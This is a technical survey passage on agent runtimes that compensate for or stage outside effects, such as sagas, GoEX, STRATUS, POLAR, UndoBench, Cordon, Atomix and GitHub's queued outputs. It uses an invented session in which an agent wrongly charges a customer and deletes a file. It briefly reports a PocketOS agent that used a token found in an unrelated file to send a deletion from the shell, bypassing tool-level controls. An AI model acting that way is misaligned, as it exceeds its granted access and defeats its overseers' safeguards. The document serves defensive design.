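Restoring a checkpoint leaves the $20 charge to the wrong customer in place, and only a compensating action can deal with it. Some agent runtimes (the software that carries out an agent's tool calls) try to automate this by pairing each action with a second one that cancels it, and running the second one when something goes wrong. They differ mainly in where the second action comes from.

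### Sagas

The idea comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted a better way to handle transactions that last for hours or days. A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until it ends, so one long transaction can hold up many short ones. A saga splits the long transaction into steps, T1 to Tn, and each step commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. In return, the programmer supplies compensating transactions, C1, C2 and so on, for the steps. The database system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

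- T1, T2, ..., Tn, if every step succeeds;
- T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1, if the saga has to stop after step j.

If a trip needs five seats and the system can reserve only three, it cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

A compensating transaction reverses a step's effect on the current value instead of restoring the old value. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations when the saga adds one, and other customers then book four more seats. Writing back 80 would drop those four bookings from the count, whereas subtracting one from 85 gives the correct number, 84.

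The system also has to keep whatever the compensation needs. As each step ends, the program registers the compensating transaction and its parameters, such as a reservation number. An ordinary database can undo an unfinished transaction from its log, but a saga interrupted by a crash may need the compensating program itself, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing that program in the database. An agent that kept its compensating scripts in the workspace could lose them when the developer restored an earlier checkpoint.

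### Actions 4 to 6 as a saga

The last three actions of the invented session could form a saga with these compensating actions:

| Action | Compensating action | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Drop the column | Add the column and reload its values from an earlier copy | The table and its old data | Any test failures that colleagues had in the meantime |
| 5. Charge $20 | Refund $20 | The customer's balance, apart from fees | Any fee the payment company keeps or the customer's bank has charged, and the customer's knowledge of the charge |
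| 6. Email the receipt | Email an apology | The customer's understanding, if they read it | The receipt in the customer's mailbox |

A standard saga wouldn't have started any of these compensations, because all three actions succeeded. The developer noticed the wrong name only afterward. To reverse such mistakes, the runtime would have to keep the saga open until the developer accepted the result.

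Reversing all three actions would also undo too much, since the developer had asked the agent to remove the column. In strict reverse order, the apology would go out before the refund, so if the email promised a refund that then failed, the shop would have sent a second false message. It would be safer to refund the money first and then send one email.

Sometimes it is better to finish the saga than to reverse it. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. If the agent has charged the right customer but the email provider is briefly unavailable, retrying the email makes more sense than refunding a correct payment.

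### GoEX and undo actions written by a model

A saga's programmer knows the steps in advance, but an agent may call an API for which nobody has written a compensating action. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GOEX*, proposed that the language model write it. Their runtime handles a call to a web API as follows:

1. The model writes the call or chooses one from the developer's list.
2. To undo the call, GoEX looks for its inverse in a table called the reversion set.
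3. If the table has no entry, GoEX asks the model to write an inverse.
4. GoEX records whether a new inverse worked, so that later calls can use this information.

Patil and colleagues accept that a generated inverse may fail and describe their approach as letting the model "be wrong at most once". One mistake may be tolerable for a chat message, but less so for a large payment. Developers who need guarantees can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the calls in it.

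For databases and files, GoEX can test an inverse before using it. The model writes the action, the inverse and a small test case, and GoEX runs them in a container to see whether the original contents return. This catches some errors, but one misunderstanding can affect all three. For example, if the model tries to undo dropping a column by adding an empty one, the test may pass when the test table has no rows.

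GoEX also offers a more reliable method for databases that support transactions. It leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. Other users may have to wait while it is open, which is the problem sagas were designed to reduce.

GoEX tries to limit the damage from actions that can't be undone, such as sending email. It checks which service the user's request names and supplies only the credentials for that service. A request to send a Slack message gives the agent no access to the user's bank. This restriction wouldn't have prevented the wrong charge, because the developer's request called for billing. Patil and colleagues describe the design but give no figures for how often the model's inverse actions work.

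### SagaLLM and compensations planned in advance

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) defines the compensating actions before the first step runs. In its main example, a language model helps plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. SagaLLM turns the finished plan into five bookings: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. The specification for each kind of booking includes its cancellation, so the model doesn't have to generate one after a failure.

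If the Cologne hotel is full, the basic saga rule cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out, in that order. SagaLLM also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the part the failure affects. This could save money, because cancelling a flight may incur a fee. If the fee were $150, the user would have $4,850 left for the new plan.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well these cancellations work. In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four scheduling problems, two about a Thanksgiving dinner and two about a wedding. In one, an accident at 1:00 triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had a driver leave for the airport just after 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions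 to prevent such errors. But Chang and Geng present example schedules, not success rates, and none of the four problems required the system to cancel a real booking or refund a payment.

### STRATUS and a stack of executed actions

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. It works with Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers and keeps them matching a written description. STRATUS can undo a change by giving Kubernetes the earlier description. This is closer to restoring than to compensating, but it affects only the resources that the agent changed.

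STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by measuring the severity of the fault before and after it:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. A repair then works as follows:

1. Two agents with read-only access detect and diagnose the fault.
2. A third agent plans a repair of at most 20 commands and runs it. STRATUS records each change and the earlier state of the affected resource on a stack.
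3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is higher, an undo agent works through the stack from the newest change to the oldest. The repair agent can then try another plan.

Severity may rise during a repair. In one example, moving programs off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the whole repair.

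Chen and colleagues prove that severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. To satisfy the second assumption, STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo and makes some others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The same substitution would have saved .env.local. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult for application data and outside interactions. The guarantee also doesn't cover what customers experience while a repair is making things worse.

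The tests used simulated cloud faults from two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 repairs | ITBench, 18 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

STRATUS solved nine of 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt per problem. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and undo plausibly explains it because a failed repair can leave a harder problem for the next attempt.

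The extra attempts took time and money. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the benchmark's agent. The ITBench result is less convincing because, in eight problems, STRATUS took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when the affected program restarted, which real faults often won't do. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites only these benchmarks as evidence for STRATUS, while it lists four other agent systems for cloud operations with reported production use.

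The severity measure also limits which mistakes STRATUS can catch. For example, charging the wrong customer triggers no alert, breaks no service agreement and harms no machine. The severity would stay the same, so under the rule STRATUS would not reverse the charge.

### POLAR and actions without a good enough inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for an inverse before the action runs. A person first writes rules describing how each tool's changes can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR does the following:

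1. It rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the calls made so far.
2. It searches the rules for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed change.
3. It scores each step of that sequence.
4. It takes the lowest score and refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists.

The score depends on the kind of inverse and on a confidence *w*, between 0 and 1, that the person assigns to each rule:

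| How the action can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| By an exact inverse | *w* |
| By an inverse that works only under a certain condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| By compensation with some loss, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Not at all, because it uses something up | 0 |
| Not at all, because it has an outside effect | 0 |

If the rules treat a refund as compensation, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the charge scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and POLAR allows it. With a loss of 0.20, the charge scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks it. If the rules class the emailed receipt as an outside effect, POLAR would block it even when it is addressed to the right customer.

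An action can also score high when its inverse would fail, because POLAR doesn't run the inverse. The score doesn't measure whether the action itself is right, so charging the wrong customer scores the same as charging the right one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They ran six models in each setting, with 150 attempts per combination. With POLAR, the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.291 to 0.473, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541. In retail, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 attempts by that model to process returns and 103 to process exchanges, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

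The improvements may have little to do with finding inverses. In one airline test, POLAR accepted only exact inverses, and because the airline rules contained none, it blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward nevertheless rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full rules. Weaker models may do better when something stops them from making changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than a simple blocker, and that task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevents.

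### Undo instructions from the service

A service's developers are better placed than a model or an outside rule-writer to know how to reverse its actions. Gyawali and colleagues, whose shell design saves old versions of overwritten files, also propose that services supply an undo routine for each API call. Every reply would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it. A service might accept an undo for only an hour, cancel a cloud server without refunding the payment, or offer no undo.

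A service that calls other services would apply the shortest of these limits. If a travel site can cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking and a hotel room within six, it would give its customer six hours to cancel, because after that it could no longer reverse the whole booking.

In the invented session, the payment company's reply could include the refund request, the charge's identifier and the last date for a refund. The harness would have to store these details outside the conversation so that a rewind would not erase them. It could also warn the developer as the refund deadline approached.

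Under the proposal, the agent receives the limits in the service's reply, after the service has acted, but it needs them before deciding whether to make the call. Services would also have to write and maintain the undo routines. Gyawali and colleagues present the idea as a direction for future APIs.

### UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover when something fails during a task. It has 36 workflows in eight areas: cloud services, customer records, databases, Git, messaging, payments, storage and support tickets. The main test used 12 of them, including renewing a subscription, making a wire transfer and paging an on-call engineer. All ran in simulated environments.

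An agent can fail such a test simply because it can't do the task. To separate this from poor recovery, Sah and colleagues ran each trial twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. They then calculated:

conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeds

In the main test, the service completed the agent's request but its reply never arrived. A recovery counted only if the final state was correct and nothing had happened twice. Sah and colleagues compared three methods: repeating the failed call up to three times, adding idempotency keys to the calls, and keeping a local journal of them.

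Two small Llama models completed the normal run in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs (83.5%) and recovered from the fault in 1,124 of those (46.7%). On the ten tasks that both could do, Llama 3.1 8B recovered in 44.5% of cases and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B in 54.2%, but the difference is too uncertain to show that either is better. Whether the agents ran with direct tool calls or LangGraph made almost no difference.

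A second test used two newer commercial models:

| Model | Normal runs completed | Recovery with simple retry | Recovery with idempotency keys | Recovery with a journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, combined | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 21.7% |

With simple retry, 65.6% of Gemini's trials and 51.3% of GLM's produced a duplicate effect. The keys helped only modestly because three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues added support for the keys to all 12, the two commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates. The service's behaviour mattered far more than the choice of model.

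The timing of the fault also made a large difference. Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four workflows with several steps, and added a method that checks the service's state before retrying:

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change but before the reply | 43.1% | 75.0% |

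A saga would be most useful when a fault occurs partway through. Checking first worked only in the cloud workflow, where the agent found that the new version of the service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked further work, and the agent needed a safe way to remove it, not just more information. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a partial upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. In the database workflow, the half-created tables no longer matched the database's own records.

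UndoBench didn't test compensating actions. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the agents had no registered inverse actions. The journal had none either, so it retried instead. The benchmark lists a fault that occurs during compensation, but the experiments didn't cover it.

### When compensation fails, is wrong or comes too late

A refund request can fail in the same ways as a charge, and repeating it without an idempotency key could refund the customer twice. The payment company might also reject the refund because the shop's balance is too low. A runtime that strictly follows reverse order would then be stuck before it could compensate for any earlier action.

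Garcia-Molina and Salem first assume, for simplicity, that only system failures, such as crashes, can interrupt a compensating transaction and that it can't abort itself. A database can restart after a crash and try again, but retrying won't make a payment company accept a refund that its rules forbid. The runtime can still run any compensations that don't depend on the refund. It should then give a person a list of what it has reversed and what it hasn't.

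A wrong compensation can be harder to notice, because the service may report success. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete a Slack message" isn't a sufficient inverse of "send a Slack message", since the delete call may also take the number of messages to remove. If the model sets that number to five when the agent sent only one message, the call could also delete four messages from other people. If a model picks the wrong identifier for a refund, the shop makes a second billing mistake without correcting the first.

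Even a correct compensation can cause harm if someone else has already responded to the original action. Suppose the wrongly charged customer complains to their bank, and the bank returns the $20. If the runtime then refunds the charge too, the customer receives $40. The runtime should therefore check the charge's current status before refunding it, just as the airline program works from the current number of reservations.

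Gyawali and colleagues suggest a similar check for files. The shell would give each file a version number and warn the user if a later command had changed the file they wanted to restore. This would catch direct conflicts but would miss many indirect ones. If one command installs a package and the next installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package, even if the two commands changed different files.

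Payments have indirect effects too. If the $20 charge had triggered a shipment from the warehouse, a refund alone would leave the customer with free goods. The shop would also have to stop the delivery or arrange a return, but the runtime couldn't determine that from the payment company's record of the charge.

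## Runtimes that delay outside effects until a check has passed

If an agent bills the wrong customer $20, a refund can return the money, but nothing can retrieve the emailed receipt. Some runtimes therefore record each outside action when the agent requests it and carry it out only after checking the whole task. Engineers call this staging, although in Git the word means choosing changes for the next commit.

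### How staging works

If the shop's agent had worked under such a runtime, the session would have gone as follows:

1. The agent requests the edit to models.py and the deletion of .env.local. The runtime makes both changes in a separate copy of the workspace, which can be a copy-on-write snapshot. The agent sees the changes, but the developer's own files stay as they were.
2. The agent requests the $20 charge. The runtime adds the request to a queue, often called an outbox, and tells the agent that the charge is waiting. It doesn't contact the payment company.
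3. The agent requests the receipt, which joins the queue.
4. When the agent finishes, the runtime checks the file changes and the queued calls together.
5. If they pass, the runtime applies the file changes to the real workspace and sends the queued calls. If they fail, it discards the copy and empties the queue.

The fifth step is the commit point. The runtime can drop the charge until then, but afterward the shop needs a refund to reverse it.

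The runtime also has to distinguish requested actions from completed ones. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that marks a queued notification as staged rather than sent. Even after the call goes out, the system waits for the provider's reply and checks it before recording the result.

A queue works only if the agent can't bypass it. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request from the shell with a token it had found in an unrelated file, so a queue attached only to its other tools would not have held the request. The runtime must also block direct network access or keep credentials away from the agent.

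### What Cordon records and checks

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a research runtime that groups everything an agent does for one task into a "semantic transaction":

*T* = (scope, intents, *R*, *W*, *D*, *E*, *O*, *G*, *A*, status)

| Part | Contents | Example from the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| scope | The task whose effects belong together | The developer's request |
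| intents | The operations the agent has requested | The edit, the deletion, the charge and so on |
| *R* | What the agent has read | models.py and the invoice |
| *W*, *D* | Local writes and deletions that Cordon can reverse | The new models.py and the missing .env.local |
| *E* | Outside actions in the queue | The charge and the receipt |
| *O* | Results, including those made from other results | The customer's details and the text of the email |
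| *G* | Links showing what each result, change or action came from | Invoice → charge |
| *A* | The agent's permissions and any approvals it still needs | Permission to bill one customer |
| status | The transaction's current stage | Active, then validating |

The links in *G* help detect harm that isn't visible in any single call. Suppose an agent reads a log containing an API key, summarizes the log and posts the summary to Slack. Each step looks reasonable, and a filter that searches the message for the exact key may find nothing if the summary has encoded or reworded it. Cordon records the path from the log to the summary to the message, so it can treat the message as derived from a secret. Tracing such paths precisely is hard because anything in the conversation could influence what the model writes next.

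Before committing, Cordon applies nine conditions, which cover three areas:

- **Flow of information:** Nothing secret, or derived from a secret, may reach an unauthorized destination, and the links must survive summarizing and other transformations.
- **Changes:** Untrusted input can't justify a sensitive change unless the change passes validation. Outside actions stay in the queue until the commit, local changes remain reversible, and every action with side effects appears in the transaction or in a log of violations.
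- **Authority:** The agent stays within the permissions for the task. Each approval applies to one action, one destination and a limited time, and Cordon keeps a record of its decisions.

The commit rule is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C*ₜ stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. A transaction may commit only if it is valid under *C*ₜ, its outside actions are still in the queue, and its local changes are still reversible.

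### How Cordon performed

The researchers built 45 risky tasks by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm: writing to sensitive files, writing to them through a command, sending out a secret, using a command to send out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. The researchers' own versions of those defences stopped 14 cases, detected five only afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

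In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them. The same rule would not have saved .env.local, because any sensible limit would allow a single deletion.

All 45 tasks were harmful, so a runtime that rejected everything would have scored just as well. Cordon is unlikely to be doing that, because the agent still succeeded in ordinary tasks with it. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent succeeded in 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, it succeeded in every task with and without Cordon. But Cordon wasn't tested on harmless tasks that closely resemble the risky ones, where false alarms are most likely.

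They also measured the cost of running the 45 tasks with different responses to Cordon's requests for approval:

| Version | Average time, including waits for approval | Approval requests | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Approve every request | 31.35 s | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | 36 | 1.42 million |
| Mixed responses | 31.12 s | 40 | 1.45 million |

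Excluding the waits, tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stopping unsafe tasks early, so harmless tasks may not finish faster. However, the version that approved every request used the fewest tokens, which fits poorly with that explanation. In daily use, approval could take far longer than the few seconds measured here if the person has left their desk.

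In 15 rollback trials, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes and let the task resume every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task never resumed correctly. Combining Git's reset and clean commands worked in 12 trials but failed when file permissions had changed. However, Cordon does much of its work before running a command, when it copies the working folder, so large projects start more slowly.

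### When Atomix lets an effect proceed

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, delay only some actions. The timing depends on a class that the developer assigns to each effect:

| Class | Examples | When Atomix runs it | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Database writes, refundable bookings | Immediately | Atomix runs a compensating action |
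| Bufferable | Local writes that can wait | At the commit | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, money transfers | At the commit | Atomix discards it |

When all the calls in a transaction have finished or joined the queue, the program coordinating the agents seals the transaction so that nobody can add more reads or effects. Atomix then waits until no earlier work can affect the same resources. It also checks that what the agent read is still current and runs any extra check the developer has supplied. It releases the delayed effects only after these checks pass.

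The waiting rule matters when several agents work at once. Atomix gives each transaction a number, called an epoch, that sets its place in the order. Each resource, such as a customer's order, has a marker called a frontier. The coordinating program moves the frontier to *e* only after every transaction on that resource with a number below *e* has finished. A transaction *T*, whose highest number is *e*(*T*), can commit only if:

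frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed

Suppose agent A, numbered 7, is trying to cancel an order, and agent B, numbered 8, is trying to change the order's delivery address. Both read version 1 of the order. B has to wait until the order's frontier reaches 8, which happens only after A has finished. A's cancellation creates version 2, so Atomix detects that B's information is out of date and makes B start again. B then finds that the order has been cancelled and has no reason to change the address.

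In 100 simulated runs with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix allowed no such conflicts, compared with an average of 4.97 per run without coordination. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but agents waited about 112 milliseconds on average. They waited about 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. Atomix added no measurable wait in these runs. In a harder test with a real model and injected faults, agents waited 635 milliseconds per run with Atomix and 1,651 milliseconds with the lock.

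Another test counted emails that went out even though the transaction behind them had failed. The causes included a failed tool, outdated information and a timeout:

| Method | Wrongly sent emails, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

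Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods that delay emails matched Atomix's zero, so the result supports delaying emails in general more than it supports Atomix.

Atomix did no better at recovering from faults than restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, the agent completed 57% of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoints, a difference well within chance. With each of six other methods, it completed 7% or less. The researchers wrote their own versions of all the alternatives, so commercial products could do better or worse.

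### What tool authors have to declare

Neither runtime requires changes to the payment company's service, but someone has to describe each tool. Cordon requires a declaration of what the tool reads and writes, what outside effects it has and which approvals it needs. Atomix requires an adapter that names the affected resources, gives the effect's class and creates an idempotency key. Some adapters also need a compensating action. The 20 adapters in the Atomix prototype average about 17 lines.

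Cordon requires less work from authors when a shell command changes files, because it runs the command in a sandbox and records which files changed. But it can't delay a network request made inside a script in the same way. Its sandbox blocks the network by default, so `python charge.py` would fail. If the developer allowed the connection, the charge would apparently go through at once, and Cordon would only log it. The shop would need a separate payment tool to put the charge in the queue.

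Atomix depends more on correct descriptions of effects. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into these descriptions and ran 200 trials of each kind of error. Naming too few resources caused 66 conflicts, and giving the wrong class let 17 irreversible actions through. Naming too many resources only slowed the agents down, so it is safer to describe effects too broadly when unsure. Cordon's researchers report no comparable test.

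### Staging in research and in products

The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* counts recovery in 27 of 435 works, but this is only a rough measure of how rare recovery is, and staging isn't counted separately. The 435 works include benchmarks and other surveys, which would have no reason to offer rollback. The 27 combine three abilities: reverting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. According to the survey, reversing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests.

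The labels are uncertain too. When a second person coded 236 of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as having rollback. The broad contrast between rollback and retrieval is more reliable, since 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information.

At least one commercial product for coding agents does use staging. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot automatically on GitHub's servers, and GitHub (2026) opened it for public preview on 11 June. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read a project but can't write to GitHub directly. It runs behind a firewall, without access to credentials, and its changes go through a queue:

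1. The agent asks to open an issue, post a comment or propose a code change, and a separate program records the request.
2. When the agent has finished, another job looks for hidden malicious instructions, leaked secrets and harmful code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes.
3. Fixed rules reject actions the developer hasn't allowed, limit their number and remove unwanted content such as certain links.
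4. A job with permission to write carries out the remaining requests.

A person doesn't have to approve the result, and depending on the settings, the last job can merge a code change automatically. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the built-in actions cover GitHub and a few project-management services, including Jira and Linear. A shop that wanted to queue card payments would have to write its own job.

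GitHub also has a feature called "staged mode", but GitHub's *Staged Mode* shows that it only previews the actions and never carries them out.

The checkpoint documentation for Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Kiro doesn't describe a queue that holds outside effects until a check has passed. An approval prompt in an interactive tool delays one call, which runs as soon as the user accepts it, before the agent has planned the rest. Cordon's researchers connected it to an unnamed commercial agent, but only for experiments.

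### When the agent needs the result first

Staging is awkward when the agent needs the result of one action to prepare the next. For example, if the receipt must quote a number that the payment company creates when it makes the charge, that number doesn't exist while the charge is in the queue.

The runtime could give the agent a placeholder, such as RECEIPT_1, to use in the email. At the commit point, it would make the charge, replace the placeholder with the real receipt number and send the email. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines temporary IDs that work this way for issues that don't exist yet. An agent can also mark one action as dependent on another, so that the second doesn't run if the first fails. Under the same rule, the runtime wouldn't send the receipt if the card was declined.

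A placeholder works when the agent only has to copy the value. If the agent's next action depends on the value, such as sending a receipt if the payment succeeds or a payment link if it fails, the agent has to prepare both actions in advance. The check also has to approve an email that is still missing a detail. And the agent may mistake the placeholder for a successful result and tell the developer that the customer has paid.

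The runtime could split the task in two, checking and releasing the charge first, then starting a second task that writes the email with the real number. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together* recommends this for GitHub's product when a later step needs issues that an earlier step creates. The second agent can respond to what happened, including a declined card. But the first check can't consider the email, because the second agent hasn't written it yet. If the second check blocks the email, the customer will have paid without getting a receipt.

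The runtime could commit the charge early, give the agent the real number and hold back only the email. Atomix treats hotel and flight reservations this way, since it can cancel them later. The agent can work normally, but the charge goes through before the check. If the check then finds that the wrong customer was charged, the runtime can drop the email but has to refund the money.

A developer using Atomix would have to decide whether a card payment is reversible or irreversible. The paper gives refundable purchases as an example of reversible effects and money transfers as an example of irreversible ones, and a card payment resembles both. If the developer classifies it as reversible, the agent gets its receipt number sooner but may charge the wrong person before anyone has checked.

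For the $20 charge, a placeholder works best because the email only has to quote the receipt number. If the shop can issue its own receipt numbers, it can avoid the problem by choosing one before the charge. Splitting suits tasks in which the next step depends on the outcome, and committing early suits actions that are easy to cancel.

### What the check has to know

Delaying an effect prevents harm only if something detects the harm before the effect is released. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that the researchers had made invalid when it had no added check of the content, and none when it had one. Its waiting rules worked as designed in both cases, but they cover order and conflicts, not whether an action is right.

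A check may pass a charge to the wrong customer because the amount is correct, the agent has permission to bill customers, and the charge exposes no secrets. GitHub acknowledges that its own checks can also pass content that seems legitimate but doesn't suit the situation.

The check needs a separate source for the correct result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a runtime called EffectMatch around this idea. Before the agent acts, the application states exactly which changes it will accept. EffectMatch then runs the agent's command inside an unfinished database transaction, collects the changes and compares them with the approved ones:

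| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The two sets of changes are the same | EffectMatch commits, if the approval is still current |
| They differ | It rolls the transaction back |
| It can't tell whether it has seen every change | It doesn't accept the result as a success |

This can catch changes that the command doesn't specify. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, but EffectMatch finds the extra record and rolls back both changes. EffectMatch also rejects outdated approvals, such as one given before the company blocked the supplier.

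EffectMatch stopped every faulty result in a test with 12 business tasks and 39 combinations of task and fault, and it let all the correct runs through. But the researchers had written the expected results by hand. A company using it would have to write rules for each kind of operation, and the check would not catch a mistake in those rules. Zhang and colleagues warn against letting the agent supply the expected result, because it would be checking its own work.

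In the invented session, a useful rule would look up the unpaid invoice in the shop's records and compare its customer and amount with those in the queued charge. A person could make the same comparison if the approval screen showed both customers' names, but not if it showed only "Charge $20?", because the customer was the only detail that was wrong.

### When only part of the queue succeeds

Queued actions can still fail after the check passes. For example, a runtime may send a charge to a payment company and a receipt to an email provider in separate requests. If the charge succeeds and the email provider rejects the message, the customer has paid but has no receipt.

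A database transaction avoids this because one system controls every change. Separate services can come close with a two-phase commit, in which each service first prepares its action and confirms that it can complete it, and a coordinator then signals them all to proceed. Ordinary email and web services don't support two-phase commit, and a runtime can't add it from outside. Atomix therefore retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and reports which actions went through.

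Releasing effects in the right order can limit the damage if one fails. If the shop charges the customer before emailing the receipt, the worst outcome is a missing receipt, which the shop can send later. If it emails first, the customer could get a receipt for a payment that never happened. GitHub's dependency rule would enforce the safer order, but GitHub notes that the rule doesn't reverse actions that have already succeeded.

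A reply can also get lost during the release, leaving the runtime with no record of whether the charge went through. Sah and colleagues found that in five workflows without idempotency support or other protection against repeats, simple retries caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an action it has already dispatched unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. This avoids a second charge, but someone may have to look up the first one by hand.

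### The charge and the receipt under staging

If the agent in the invented session had used payment and email tools connected to one of these runtimes, the results would have depended on the check and on how the developer had classified the charge:

| Arrangement | Action 5: $20 charge | Action 6: emailed receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait, and the check compares the charge with the invoice | Never happens | Never happens |
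| Both wait, but the check doesn't look at the customer | Goes to the wrong customer | Goes to the wrong customer |
| The charge runs early, and the check compares it with the invoice | Happens, then needs a refund | Never happens |

In the first arrangement, the developer doesn't have to refund or apologize to anyone. The correct customer still owes $20, so the agent has to prepare a new charge and receipt, which must also pass the check.
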